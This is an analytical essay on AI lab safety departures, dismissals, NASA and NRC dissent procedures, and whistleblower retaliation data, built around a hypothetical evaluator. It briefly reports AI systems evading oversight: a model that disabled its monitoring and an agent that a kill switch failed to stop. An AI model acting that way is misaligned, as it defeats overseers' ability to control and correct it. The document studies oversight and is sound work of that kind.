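Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, was one of two researchers who resigned within days of each other in February 2026. His team's work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In a letter to colleagues, which he also posted publicly, he wrote that the world was "in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complained that the letter was painfully short of specifics. Sharma named no decision he wanted Anthropic to change, and said he hoped to study poetry.

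Zoë Hitzig's objection was more concrete. She left OpenAI after two years over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In an essay in *The New York Times*, she argued that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationships, and that a business selling advertising against those conversations would have reasons to manipulate those users. OpenAI had said it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue but didn't respond to Scripps News about her essay. The product decision she opposed concerned how OpenAI makes money from a model, not whether the model is safe to run.

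When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he published a post accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its staff must stay six months before any equity vests. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation.

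Giving up that equity is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right or that he had seen wrongdoing. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared what a race would eventually lead the company to do, such as skip steps in oversight. That fear is reasonable, but it gives a regulator very little to act on.

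Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and the chief executives who called for a slowdown that week added to it. Dario Amodei made his call on 12 September and committed to letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Coxon may have hastened that call, but Anthropic's security incidents and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter had come first, and I doubt one resignation explains much of the change in policy.

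### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* headlined "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, finds problems and then strengthens the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable. His examples included the Hugging Face attack and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, a later incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent. He wanted companies to borrow safety expertise from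 fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported that he also wanted new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and that he wanted it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

Robinson's argument applies to a return to service because iterative deployment is also the usual justification for bringing a withdrawn model back under monitoring. If he is right, monitored use is a poor substitute for finding the problem before the model returns. But he was arguing about the whole method, and an approver could accept his general point and still think a particular model was ready.

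OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its monitoring and its work with outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, which supports its reply and shows that it didn't need a resignation to hold a model back.

### Three dismissals in autumn 2026

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had worked on monitoring its models. They had raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that could speed up progress while making systems harder to understand or control.

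*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected three researchers of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with that person on Signal. A week later, the company called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

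The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

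In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI said that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It didn't say what the further breach was. Financial Express published the text in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the three dismissed researchers.

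I don't think the public evidence supports a confident view either way. Model designs are valuable secrets, and even Anthropic tells its staff not to share them with the METR evaluators it lets inside. The researchers' disappearing messages could mean they were hiding something or just had ordinary security habits. But OpenAI has asked people to trust its finding about three of its most outspoken employees, and it won't describe that finding. Nolan (2026) concludes more narrowly in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, the laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, which is true whoever is right.

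The three wrote to OpenAI's directors, its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, the bodies an overruled evaluator would want to reach. They asked the company to keep its models monitorable, protect open discussion and honour its promise to host outside auditors. They feared the company would use their dismissal to justify ending that work, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. OpenAI said it was already finalising the contracts, which it announced in November.

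The dismissals may also discourage public criticism. Shortly before he was dismissed, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### Zarkesh's letter

In late November another former Anthropic employee, Shaya Zarkesh, explained why he had quit in about August after leading a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he argues that people who believe their company is the most responsible one find it easy to justify compromises that keep it ahead. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed for any decision that risked falling behind. He also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for delaying its next large training run and moving researchers to safety work.

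Zarkesh's account would help explain why even well-meaning people might reject a tester's objection to a model's return. An approver who thinks the world is safer with their company in the lead will see a month's delay as a safety risk. But Zarkesh does not describe a specific case in which this happened.

### What the cases have in common

| Departure | Raised inside first? | About a particular model or product? | Authority or public | Cost to the person | Change by the company |
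| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | No | Public | Left his team; soon joined Anthropic | Board committee formed 11 days later; link unproven |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes, by his account | No | Public | Risked nearly $2 million but kept it | Dropped non-disparagement terms |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Yes | Yes, adult mode | Neither at first; the press reported it | Her job | Reportedly shelved adult mode; her influence unclear |
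| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Unclear | No | Public | Unknown | None known |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Unclear | Yes, advertising in ChatGPT | Public | Unknown | None known |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Unclear | No | Public | All his Anthropic equity | Outside evaluators promised days later; several causes |
| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Unclear | No | Public | Unknown | None known |
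| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | Yes | Partly, new model designs | OpenAI's board, then the public | Their jobs | Signed contracts with assessors that it was already negotiating |
| Zarkesh, Anthropic, August 2026 | Unclear | No | Public | Unknown | None known |

Six of the nine cases in the table concern no particular model or product, and none concerns a return to service, which may be why they changed so little about deployment. A company can quickly delete a clause from a contract, but it can't resolve a complaint about its culture as fast.

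None of these people is publicly known to have gone first to a government authority. Other former OpenAI staff went to one in April 2025, when they signed an open letter asking California's attorney general to stop the company's restructuring. Goldman, in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that they saw it as a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission. The following month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The final terms gave the Safety and Security Committee its authority to halt releases. Charities and academics had been pressing for similar things, so the former staff deserve only part of the credit. Still, they took a specific request to an official whose approval the company needed, and the result may be useful to an evaluator who still works at OpenAI.

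People also leave for mixed reasons. Landymore suspects that many public resignations are meant to absolve the employee of blame and advertise them or a new venture. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports accusations that some resignations are part of a coordinated effort to turn people against AI, which those involved deny. Mixed motives don't make a technical claim false, but they mean that outsiders should give more weight to what a departing employee can document than to the departure itself.

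### What a former employee keeps

The evaluator in the invented example would lose access to the model, her best asset, on the day she left. She could no longer replay the original incidents or edit the tests, and her knowledge would go out of date as soon as engineers retrained the model. If she took copies of the results, the company could accuse her of taking trade secrets.

An employee's duty of confidentiality would survive her departure. She can say that she has lost confidence in the company, but usually can't publish the numbers that led her to that view. This probably accounts for some of the vagueness that irritates readers of resignation letters. She also keeps her immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act after she leaves.

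An employee who resigns or is dismissed normally keeps her vested equity and loses the rest. Her former employer has less power over the vested equity if she can sell it freely. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its former staff will depend on the company less once any restrictions on early sales expire.

Legal protection is weaker for someone who resigns than for someone the company dismisses. SB 53 mainly restricts what an employer does to an employee, so it offers little to someone who has left. California courts treat a resignation as a dismissal only if the employer deliberately created, or knowingly allowed, conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have had to leave. Losing an argument about test results falls well short of that standard. An evaluator who intends to leave anyway would do better to report to the Attorney General first, while she is still a covered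 employee and can check her evidence.

### The case for staying

Many people in the field think safety staff do more good by staying, and for this problem I think they are mostly right. Someone inside can ask for another test before a model returns. Researchers who still worked at OpenAI flagged the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI held it back. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left, according to Kokotajlo in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Whatever the public learned from those who spoke, these departures left the remaining staff with fewer colleagues to support an objection.

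Suppose the evaluator expects to review six returns to service over the next two years and has a one in ten chance of changing each decision. Her chance of changing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If she resigns over the first, she gives up her chance of changing the other five. The estimate assumes that managers keep showing her the results and don't start treating her as the person who always objects.

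Robinson made the best case against staying. He wrote that he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were so busy with the next launch that they had almost no time for it. He concluded that the incentives had to come from outside. Zarkesh adds that he didn't see how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left. Korbak, Balesni and Wang stayed and argued until OpenAI dismissed them.

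Robinson and the advocates of staying are partly talking about different things. Months of public pressure may well change how a company approaches safety, and former staff can apply that pressure more freely. But a decision to bring back one model after an 11-day pause depends on who takes part in it that week, so an evaluator who resigns in protest on the second day leaves the officer with one fewer objection to answer.

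## Formal dissent procedures in spaceflight and nuclear regulation

An evaluator who stays at her company needs a way to contest a judgement that breaks no rule. At NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), written procedures let employees put their disagreement with a technical decision on record and require a more senior person to answer it. David Robinson urged AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation.

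### Discovery's launch in 2006

In 2003 a piece of foam from the fuel tank hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven crew died. When Discovery flew in July 2005, its tank also shed a large piece of foam. NASA removed the ramps that piece came from but kept the ice-frost ramps, which cover 34 brackets with foam to stop dangerous ice from forming. Engineers had a new design for these, but it did worse than the old one in a wind tunnel, so managers decided to fly the old design for a few more missions (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*).

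NASA's risk matrix rated the ramps on the shuttle's fuel tank "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam from them would probably come off with catastrophic results at some point in the shuttle's 17 remaining flights (Harwood, *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*, 2006). Some engineers thought the rating was too high. The programme manager, Wayne Hale, who had helped to set it, said his main aim was to make sure the problem got proper attention (Harwood, *Hale says no pressure due to 2010 shuttle deadline*, 2006). The rating was therefore partly a signal to management, which makes it harder to read as an estimate of risk.

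The readiness review for Discovery's next flight, STS-121, ended on 17 June 2006. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief safety officer, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, voted against launching until NASA had redesigned the ramps. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He thought the risk was lower than they did, and he wanted to finish the International Space Station before the shuttle retired in 2010. If foam damaged Discovery, the crew could shelter on the station while a second shuttle came to fetch them.

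Senior managers must sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness before a launch. O'Connor and Scolese both signed, but they crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and added handwritten notes. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go based upon potential loss of vehicle" but would not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the station. O'Connor also wrote that he was "no go", but added that he would not appeal Griffin's acceptance of the risk and that he concurred with proceeding. Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, reported that both men had declined to concur, which slightly oversimplifies O'Connor's position.

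The dissent was public before the launch date of 1 July. On 19 June NASA (2006) issued a statement in which the two men said the agency should redesign the ramps before the flight, but that they didn't consider the foam a threat to the crew's safe return. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that NASA also released the review documents, including the certificate.

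They said they did not appeal because the crew could take refuge on the station. There was also no obvious person to appeal to, because a NASA employee can take a dissent only as far as the administrator, and Griffin, who held that post, had already decided.

The refuge made the worst outcome survivable no matter how much foam came off. The evaluator in the invented example can't rely on her company's fallback in the same way, because the fallback is to monitor the model closely and this model has a history of disabling its monitoring.

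After two weather delays, Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. Some foam came off the tank but did no serious damage.

The safe flight is very weak evidence about who was right. If "probable" means a 50% chance of disaster over 17 flights, and every flight is equally risky, the chance on any one flight is about 4%, since 0.96¹⁷ is roughly 0.5. Suppose an observer beforehand thought the true figure was equally likely to be 4% or 0.4%. A safe flight has a 96% chance under the first figure and a 99.6% chance under the second, so the observer's confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 49%. Similarly, a model's good behavior in its first month back gives an approver little evidence about the risk of a rare but severe failure.

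### Technical authority and the right to go higher

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme, so that the managers responsible for schedule and cost would not also waive safety requirements. NASA now has three of these authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe separate lines of authority running down from the administrator, one to programme managers and others to the technical authorities. If people in different lines disagree, the dispute goes up a level in each line.

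NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against NASA's best interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. No one needs to have broken a rule, but some objections don't qualify. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a training presentation on an earlier version of the rules, gives examples such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." A dissenter needs a sound rationale and must specifically request the process.

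Management must then document its decision, give it to the dissenter and keep it in the project's records, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome or how management handled the process can appeal one level at a time, up to the administrator.

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold because rubber seals in the boosters might fail. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice-president signed it instead. The seals failed and seven people died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials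 who made the final decision hadn't known of the engineers' original advice.

Griffin, by contrast, knew what his chief engineer and safety officer thought, and had to overrule them in a public document. This was an improvement, but it didn't give them a veto. Both ultimately answered to the administrator, who is responsible for the schedule as well as safety, much like the chief executive of an AI company.

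The procedure also works best for people near the top. O'Connor and Scolese attended the review and had to sign the certificate. A junior engineer would have had to take a dissent up to Griffin one level at a time in the two weeks between the review and the planned launch.

### Objecting before the NRC decides

The NRC licenses and inspects American nuclear reactors. It has one dissent procedure for draft decisions and another for decisions it has already made.

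Employees use the non-concurrence process while a draft document is circulating for approval. Under the rules the NRC (2020) published that November, any employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document, or has to approve it, can file a non-concurrence. Other employees may ask managers for permission to take part. Contractors can't use the process. Employees normally have to discuss the problem informally before filing.

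The employee fills in a form with her reasons and proposed alternatives, and can ask for a written evaluation. Her supervisor adds comments, and a manager senior to the person signing the document decides how to respond. The completed form stays with the final document, including when the document goes to the commissioners who run the agency.

The most useful feature of the NRC's dissent process for someone in the evaluator's position is that the agency generally can't issue a disputed document until it has finished the process. Managers should adjust the schedule if necessary and may not hold the dissenting employee accountable for the delay. An equivalent rule at an AI company would keep a model offline until someone had answered the evaluator's objection.

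The hold has an exception. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, notes that the official signing the document could go ahead before the evaluation was complete if there was a "compelling reason". Harrison recommended that the official first coordinate with the director of the NRC's Office of Enforcement, which runs the process. AI companies would need a similar exception for emergencies, but an executive trying to meet a launch date might invoke it too often.

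### Objecting after the NRC has decided

Once the NRC has taken a position, an employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. The rules the NRC approved in July 2023 (NRC, 2023) don't allow anonymous filings, but a manager can file on behalf of someone who wants to stay unnamed. A filing must describe the disagreement, how much it matters for safety, and what could happen if the NRC doesn't change its position.

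A panel, normally of three people, reviews the opinion. The person who filed it can suggest members, and one of them should normally be chosen. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, normally from another office, and can't be the filer's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. It may not consider the filer's motives.

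The panel's report is not binding. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing. The reviewers are largely independent, but the person who decides may be defending their own office's work. Contractors can't appeal, but an employee can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them.

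When the case closes, the person who filed it can ask the NRC to make the file public, though managers decide whether to release it and what to redact. The NRC keeps the files for 30 years. In June 2010 it released the file on a 2008 opinion about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling (NRC, 2010). The file included the appeal and the office director's reply, so outsiders could follow the argument.

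The NRC's position stands while it reviews an opinion, and the filer has to carry out any work that follows from that position. The exception is when the opinion appears to raise an immediate danger, in which case senior officials should act. Under the 2023 rules, the NRC aimed to decide within 135 business days. An employee then had 15 business days to appeal, and the appeal could take another 77, for a total of 227 business days, or more than 10 months.

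One of the two emergency generators for the third reactor at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator out of service, but the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that the NRC approved both requests and that at least one member of its staff filed a formal opinion against the approvals. A 62-day permission would expire long before a 135-business-day review of that opinion ended, so the NRC could learn from the review only after the reactor had run for the extra weeks.

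### How often staff dissent, and what puts them off

Staff use the two procedures about 10 times a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). This could somewhat reassure an AI company worried about constant objections. The low number could also mean that colleagues settle most disagreements informally, or that staff are afraid to file. Harrison similarly says that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

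Reliable figures on how often a filing changes a decision are hard to find. The NRC's tracking data confirmed complaints that the procedures were slow, but Harrison could not use the data to test the other complaints. Senior managers largely agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to raise concerns and get an answer. That is a respectable aim, but achieving it wouldn't help an evaluator who wants to keep a model offline.

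Harrison collected more than 400 concerns from interviews, surveys and earlier reviews. People who had filed worried mostly about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who decided their cases worried mostly about how long the procedures took. Interviews suggested that employees were less likely to file if they expected a bad experience, and one main reason they expected one was that they thought filing was ineffective. Some also feared consequences for themselves. The NRC considered the problem serious enough to commission a separate study of reprisals that year.

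Nieh, of the NRC, reported to Congress in a letter that there were no confirmed cases in fiscal year 2025 of a supervisor failing to meet the required standards for protecting whistleblowers. This is mildly reassuring, but it counts only confirmed failures. An employee who gets duller assignments after filing a dissent may never complain, or may be unable to prove the connection.

### The faster procedure of 2026

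In March 2026 the NRC cut its target times to 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence, compared with 59 in the past, and 11 to 21 business days for a differing professional opinion. Staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials of the new non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 business days, or about 10 calendar days. A review at that speed could just have fitted within OpenAI's autumn pause, which lasted 11 days.

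Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the changes would not make reviews less thorough, but two trials can't establish that. Some of the pressure for speed came from outside the agency. Congress had told the NRC to keep the delay from a dissent in proportion to the dissent's importance for safety, and an executive order had called for the agency to be more efficient.

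A new screening tool ranks each dissent by its importance for safety and gives fewer resources to the minor ones. This is sensible when both sides agree on what is minor, but the evaluator's objection is that the measured rate of 0.5% understates the danger. If the company ranked her dissent by that rate, it would give the least attention to the objection that most needed a second look. A company that copied the tool would do better to rank each dissent by how bad things would be if the dissenter were right.

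### What a private company could copy

| Feature | NASA | NRC | At an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written record | Kept with the project's records | Kept with the document or in a case file | Easy to adopt |
| Reviewer outside the chain of command | Technical authorities | Panel, for decisions already made | Possible, but reviewers share an employer and often own its shares |
| Answer before the decision takes effect | Depends on the launch schedule | Required for drafts, with an exception | Possible, but it costs time |
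| Written answer | Yes | Yes, though for drafts only on request | Easy to adopt |
| Public access | NASA may release documents | Possible release, and requests under freedom of information law | Voluntary |
| Investigator outside management | Inspector general | Inspector general | Needs an outside body |

The first four features don't require a statute. A company could tell the evaluator to write her objection in one or two pages, appoint a panel of three people who hadn't worked on the model's return, let her name one of them, and keep the model offline until the officer had answered the panel's report in writing. The panel could ask for the tests she wants, such as replaying edited versions of the original incidents. The officer could still overrule everyone, but he'd have to explain why in a document the board could later read.

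Private companies already use parts of these procedures. Harrison compared the NRC with several other organisations, including the drug company Pfizer, which had an ombudsman to help staff resolve disputes outside the normal chain of command. Pfizer's system focused on compliance, but the NRC needed a broader one. AI companies have the same gap, because their formal investigations mainly cover breaches and misconduct.

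The strongest argument against copying the hold is that a delay hurts an AI company more than a regulator. The NRC doesn't earn money from the reactors it licenses, and it has no rival that could get ahead while it reviews a dissent. NASA is a closer comparison because it builds and operates what it reviews, and its procedure didn't stop Griffin from putting the station's schedule ahead of two senior objections. A company could limit the harm by capping the hold at, say, eight working days, after which the officer could proceed if he had answered the dissent in writing.

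Secrecy is another difficulty. Few people at an AI company both understand a model's tests and had no part in its return to service, and executives may not want to show the model's internal design to more staff. A panel would still need someone from outside the project, or it would only repeat the original decision.

Public status helps with the last two rows of the table, but it doesn't guarantee independence. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* describes how President Trump dismissed a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chair and required White House review of the agency's draft rules. At NASA, executives said in June 2025 that they wanted to make the technical authority more "efficient", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The next month, more than 280 current and former employees sent the interim administrator a formal dissent against cuts and other changes at the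 agency, the magazine Flying reported. The technical authority was among the subjects of that dissent.

### What AI companies have now

OpenAI's policy comes closest to these procedures among those AI companies have published, because its Compliance team can review a safety decision that broke no rule. But the review has no deadline, and the model doesn't have to stay offline during it. Anthropic's staff feedback on Risk Reports leaves a written record, but it may come long after a model has returned to service. Other companies have published so little that they could have a better procedure without outsiders knowing.

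As news outlets reported it, Robinson's proposal was general. The commitment to pause in Stelling and colleagues' benchmark is more specific, and would help an evaluator who could show that a control was missing. It would do less for the evaluator a dissent procedure would serve, who thinks the controls only appear to work.

A company could make such a procedure much harder to ignore by writing it into its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires a large developer to follow. If the framework called for a written answer before a disputed model returned, an officer who brought the model back without one would break the law, and any employee could report it to the Attorney General. The evaluator in version A would then have a breach as easy to prove as the missing document in version B. The officer could avoid a breach by writing a poor answer, and the company could later drop the requirement,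 but only publicly.

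## Surveys and records of what happens to whistleblowers

Nobody has published figures on how often AI companies punish whistleblowers, or how often their reports change anything. The available evidence comes from other industries and mostly concerns fraud and other breaches of law. Two of the figures that campaigners quote most are also easy to misread.

### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project and one from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Slightly more than half involved companies, and nearly all the rest involved governments. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and press reports, then filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation,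 the wrongdoing and the motives. They left a field blank if they weren't confident of the answer, so many of their results are ranges. For example, 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and three more may have, a range of 57% to 67%.

The retaliation included harassment (27% to 37%) and unjust dismissal (20% to 30%), and four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half of the whistleblowers and helped the careers of at least 17%. At least 87% had a moral motive, a third had a grudge and 27% had a financial motive; some had more than one of these motives. Half reported first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it.

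These cases overstate the danger of an ordinary report. Both lists favour famous cases, and cases often become famous because the whistleblower was dismissed. The researchers say the sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded. The sample is so small that, even if it were drawn at random from all whistleblowers, the true retaliation rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%.

Surveys of ordinary workers find much lower rates. In the 2013 National Business Ethics Survey, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 15% in 2009, according to the law firm Mahany & Ertl. These figures are self-reported, and many of the reports were presumably about small matters. An evaluator who tries to keep an important model offline probably faces a higher risk of retaliation than the average worker surveyed.

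Beri and Baker recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers that would pay rewards, protect people from retaliation, accept anonymous tips and advise people who aren't sure they have reasonable cause. Only four of the 30 people they studied used a process that could have paid them, so the argument for rewards rests mostly on experiments and economic models by other researchers. The evidence for protection is also indirect. At least 43% of the sample worried about retaliation, but they all reported anyway. Beri and Baker gathered some information about colleagues who stayed silent, but it was too sparse to publish.

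### Complaints to the Labor Department

The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws. In fiscal 2023, the latest year listed on its statistics page as of May 2026, OSHA decided 3,649 complaints. It upheld 23 (0.6%), recorded settlements in 24% and dismissed 59%. Employees withdrew most of the rest.

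About three-quarters of those complaints fell under the general workplace safety law. The table totals six years of OSHA's counts for three laws closer to the evaluator's situation. Sarbanes-Oxley covers staff of publicly traded companies, the aviation law is the source of the procedures in Senator Grassley's AI whistleblower bill, and the nuclear law protects people who work at reactors.

| Law, fiscal 2018–2023 | Complaints decided | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to federal court |
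| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All laws | 19,003 | 1% | 24% | 57% | 16% | 2% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 1% | 19% | 58% | 10% | 11% |
| Aviation | 484 | 3% | 17% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
| Nuclear | 159 | 1% | 27% | 57% | 11% | 4% |

"Settled" includes cases that ended in a settlement after OSHA referred them to another authority, according to Safety News Alert. Employees who complain therefore get something about a quarter of the time, nearly always through a settlement, and the tables don't show the terms. Sarbanes-Oxley puts much the same heavy burden of proof on the employer as SB 53 does, so a burden that favours employees evidently doesn't guarantee them many formal wins at this stage.

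The low share of upheld complaints may understate how many were well founded. Employers may settle the strongest ones early, and investigators can do poor work. Government auditors found that about 80% of OSHA's whistleblower investigations in the year to October 2009 failed to meet at least one of eight essential requirements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. The legal scholar Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Only 3.6% of whistleblowers won at the first stage and 6.5% on appeal, and he found that officials had read the law too narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. Both studies are old, and OSHA may have improved since.

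OSHA's tables don't record how long cases take, but they imply that at least one in nine Sarbanes-Oxley complaints waited about six months, because an employee can move a complaint to federal court only after 180 days without a final decision. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that OSHA took nearly four years to investigate the complaint of John Barnett, who had raised safety concerns at Boeing.

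According to JD Supra, a budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would leave OSHA with 76 whistleblower staff, about 67% of the current number, to handle complaints under the workplace safety law.

### Tips and awards at the SEC

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the year before. Excluding their tips, the number rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000, a much steeper increase than in the totals. Only 11% of the 2025 tips were about corporate disclosures and finances, the category that would best fit a misleading statement to investors about a model.

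The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025 and denied awards to 275. The previous year it had awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to the whistleblower law firm Phillips & Cohen. Awards usually come years after the tip, so dividing a year's award recipients by its tips doesn't give a tipster's chance of an award. It also doesn't give the share of tips that were useful, because a useful tip can fall short of the SEC's $1 million threshold, and one whistleblower whose information substantially advanced an investigation got nothing in 2025 because the SEC hadn't collected any money.

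### Who reported internally first

AIWI argues that internal channels deserve scrutiny because most insiders use them first, and cites "75% of successful cases at the SEC, 2021". That figure, from the SEC's report for fiscal 2021, covers only the award recipients who were insiders. According to National Law Review's account of the report, about 60% of that year's recipients were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported, and more than 75% of those insiders had raised the concern internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew about it.

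The SEC made awards to 108 people that year, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2022). That works out to about 65 insiders, of whom at least 49 or so, roughly 45% of all recipients, had either reported internally or believed that the right people knew. Some of the 49 may therefore never have reported anything internally. Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022) noted that a larger share of the successful insiders had skipped internal reporting than in earlier years. The SEC's 2025 report gives no comparable figure.

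AIWI's general point is still plausible, but the 75% figure can't show how well internal reporting works. It leaves out everyone who gave up, and everyone who had no reason to go to the SEC because their company fixed the problem.

### What the 95% figure leaves out

AIWI also writes that 95% of retaliation cases documented by the SEC involve people who first reported internally. The figure most likely comes from a working paper by a group at a whistleblower law firm, not from an SEC record. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024) announced the paper that January.

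*Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, examines published decisions in retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank from 2010 to 2018. In the 102 cases where it was clear how the employee had reported, 91% had reported only internally, 5% only to the government, and 4% both. In 18 of the 19 cases where a judge or official had ruled that the retaliation was illegal, the employee had reported only internally.

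This figure is the share of retaliation cases that followed an internal report. An employee needs to know the share of internal reports that lead to retaliation. Suppose 1,000 people report misconduct, 950 to their company and 50 to the government, and employers retaliate against 20% of each group. Internal reporters would then make up 190 of the 200 retaliation cases, or 95%, even though they faced the same 20% risk as external reporters.

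The same 200 cases would imply different risks if the numbers of reporters were different. If 750 people had reported internally and 250 externally, the risks would be about 25% and 4%, and internal reporting would be far more dangerous. A proper estimate would need the number of people who reported internally, which is missing, and a count of every case of retaliation among them, including those that ended in a settlement, in private arbitration or with no complaint.

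Kohn and colleagues say that internal reporters "face higher rates of retaliation". Their counts can't establish this, but it could still be true. An employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, and the SEC accepts anonymous tips. The evaluator would have little anonymity, though, because she has already argued with the officer.

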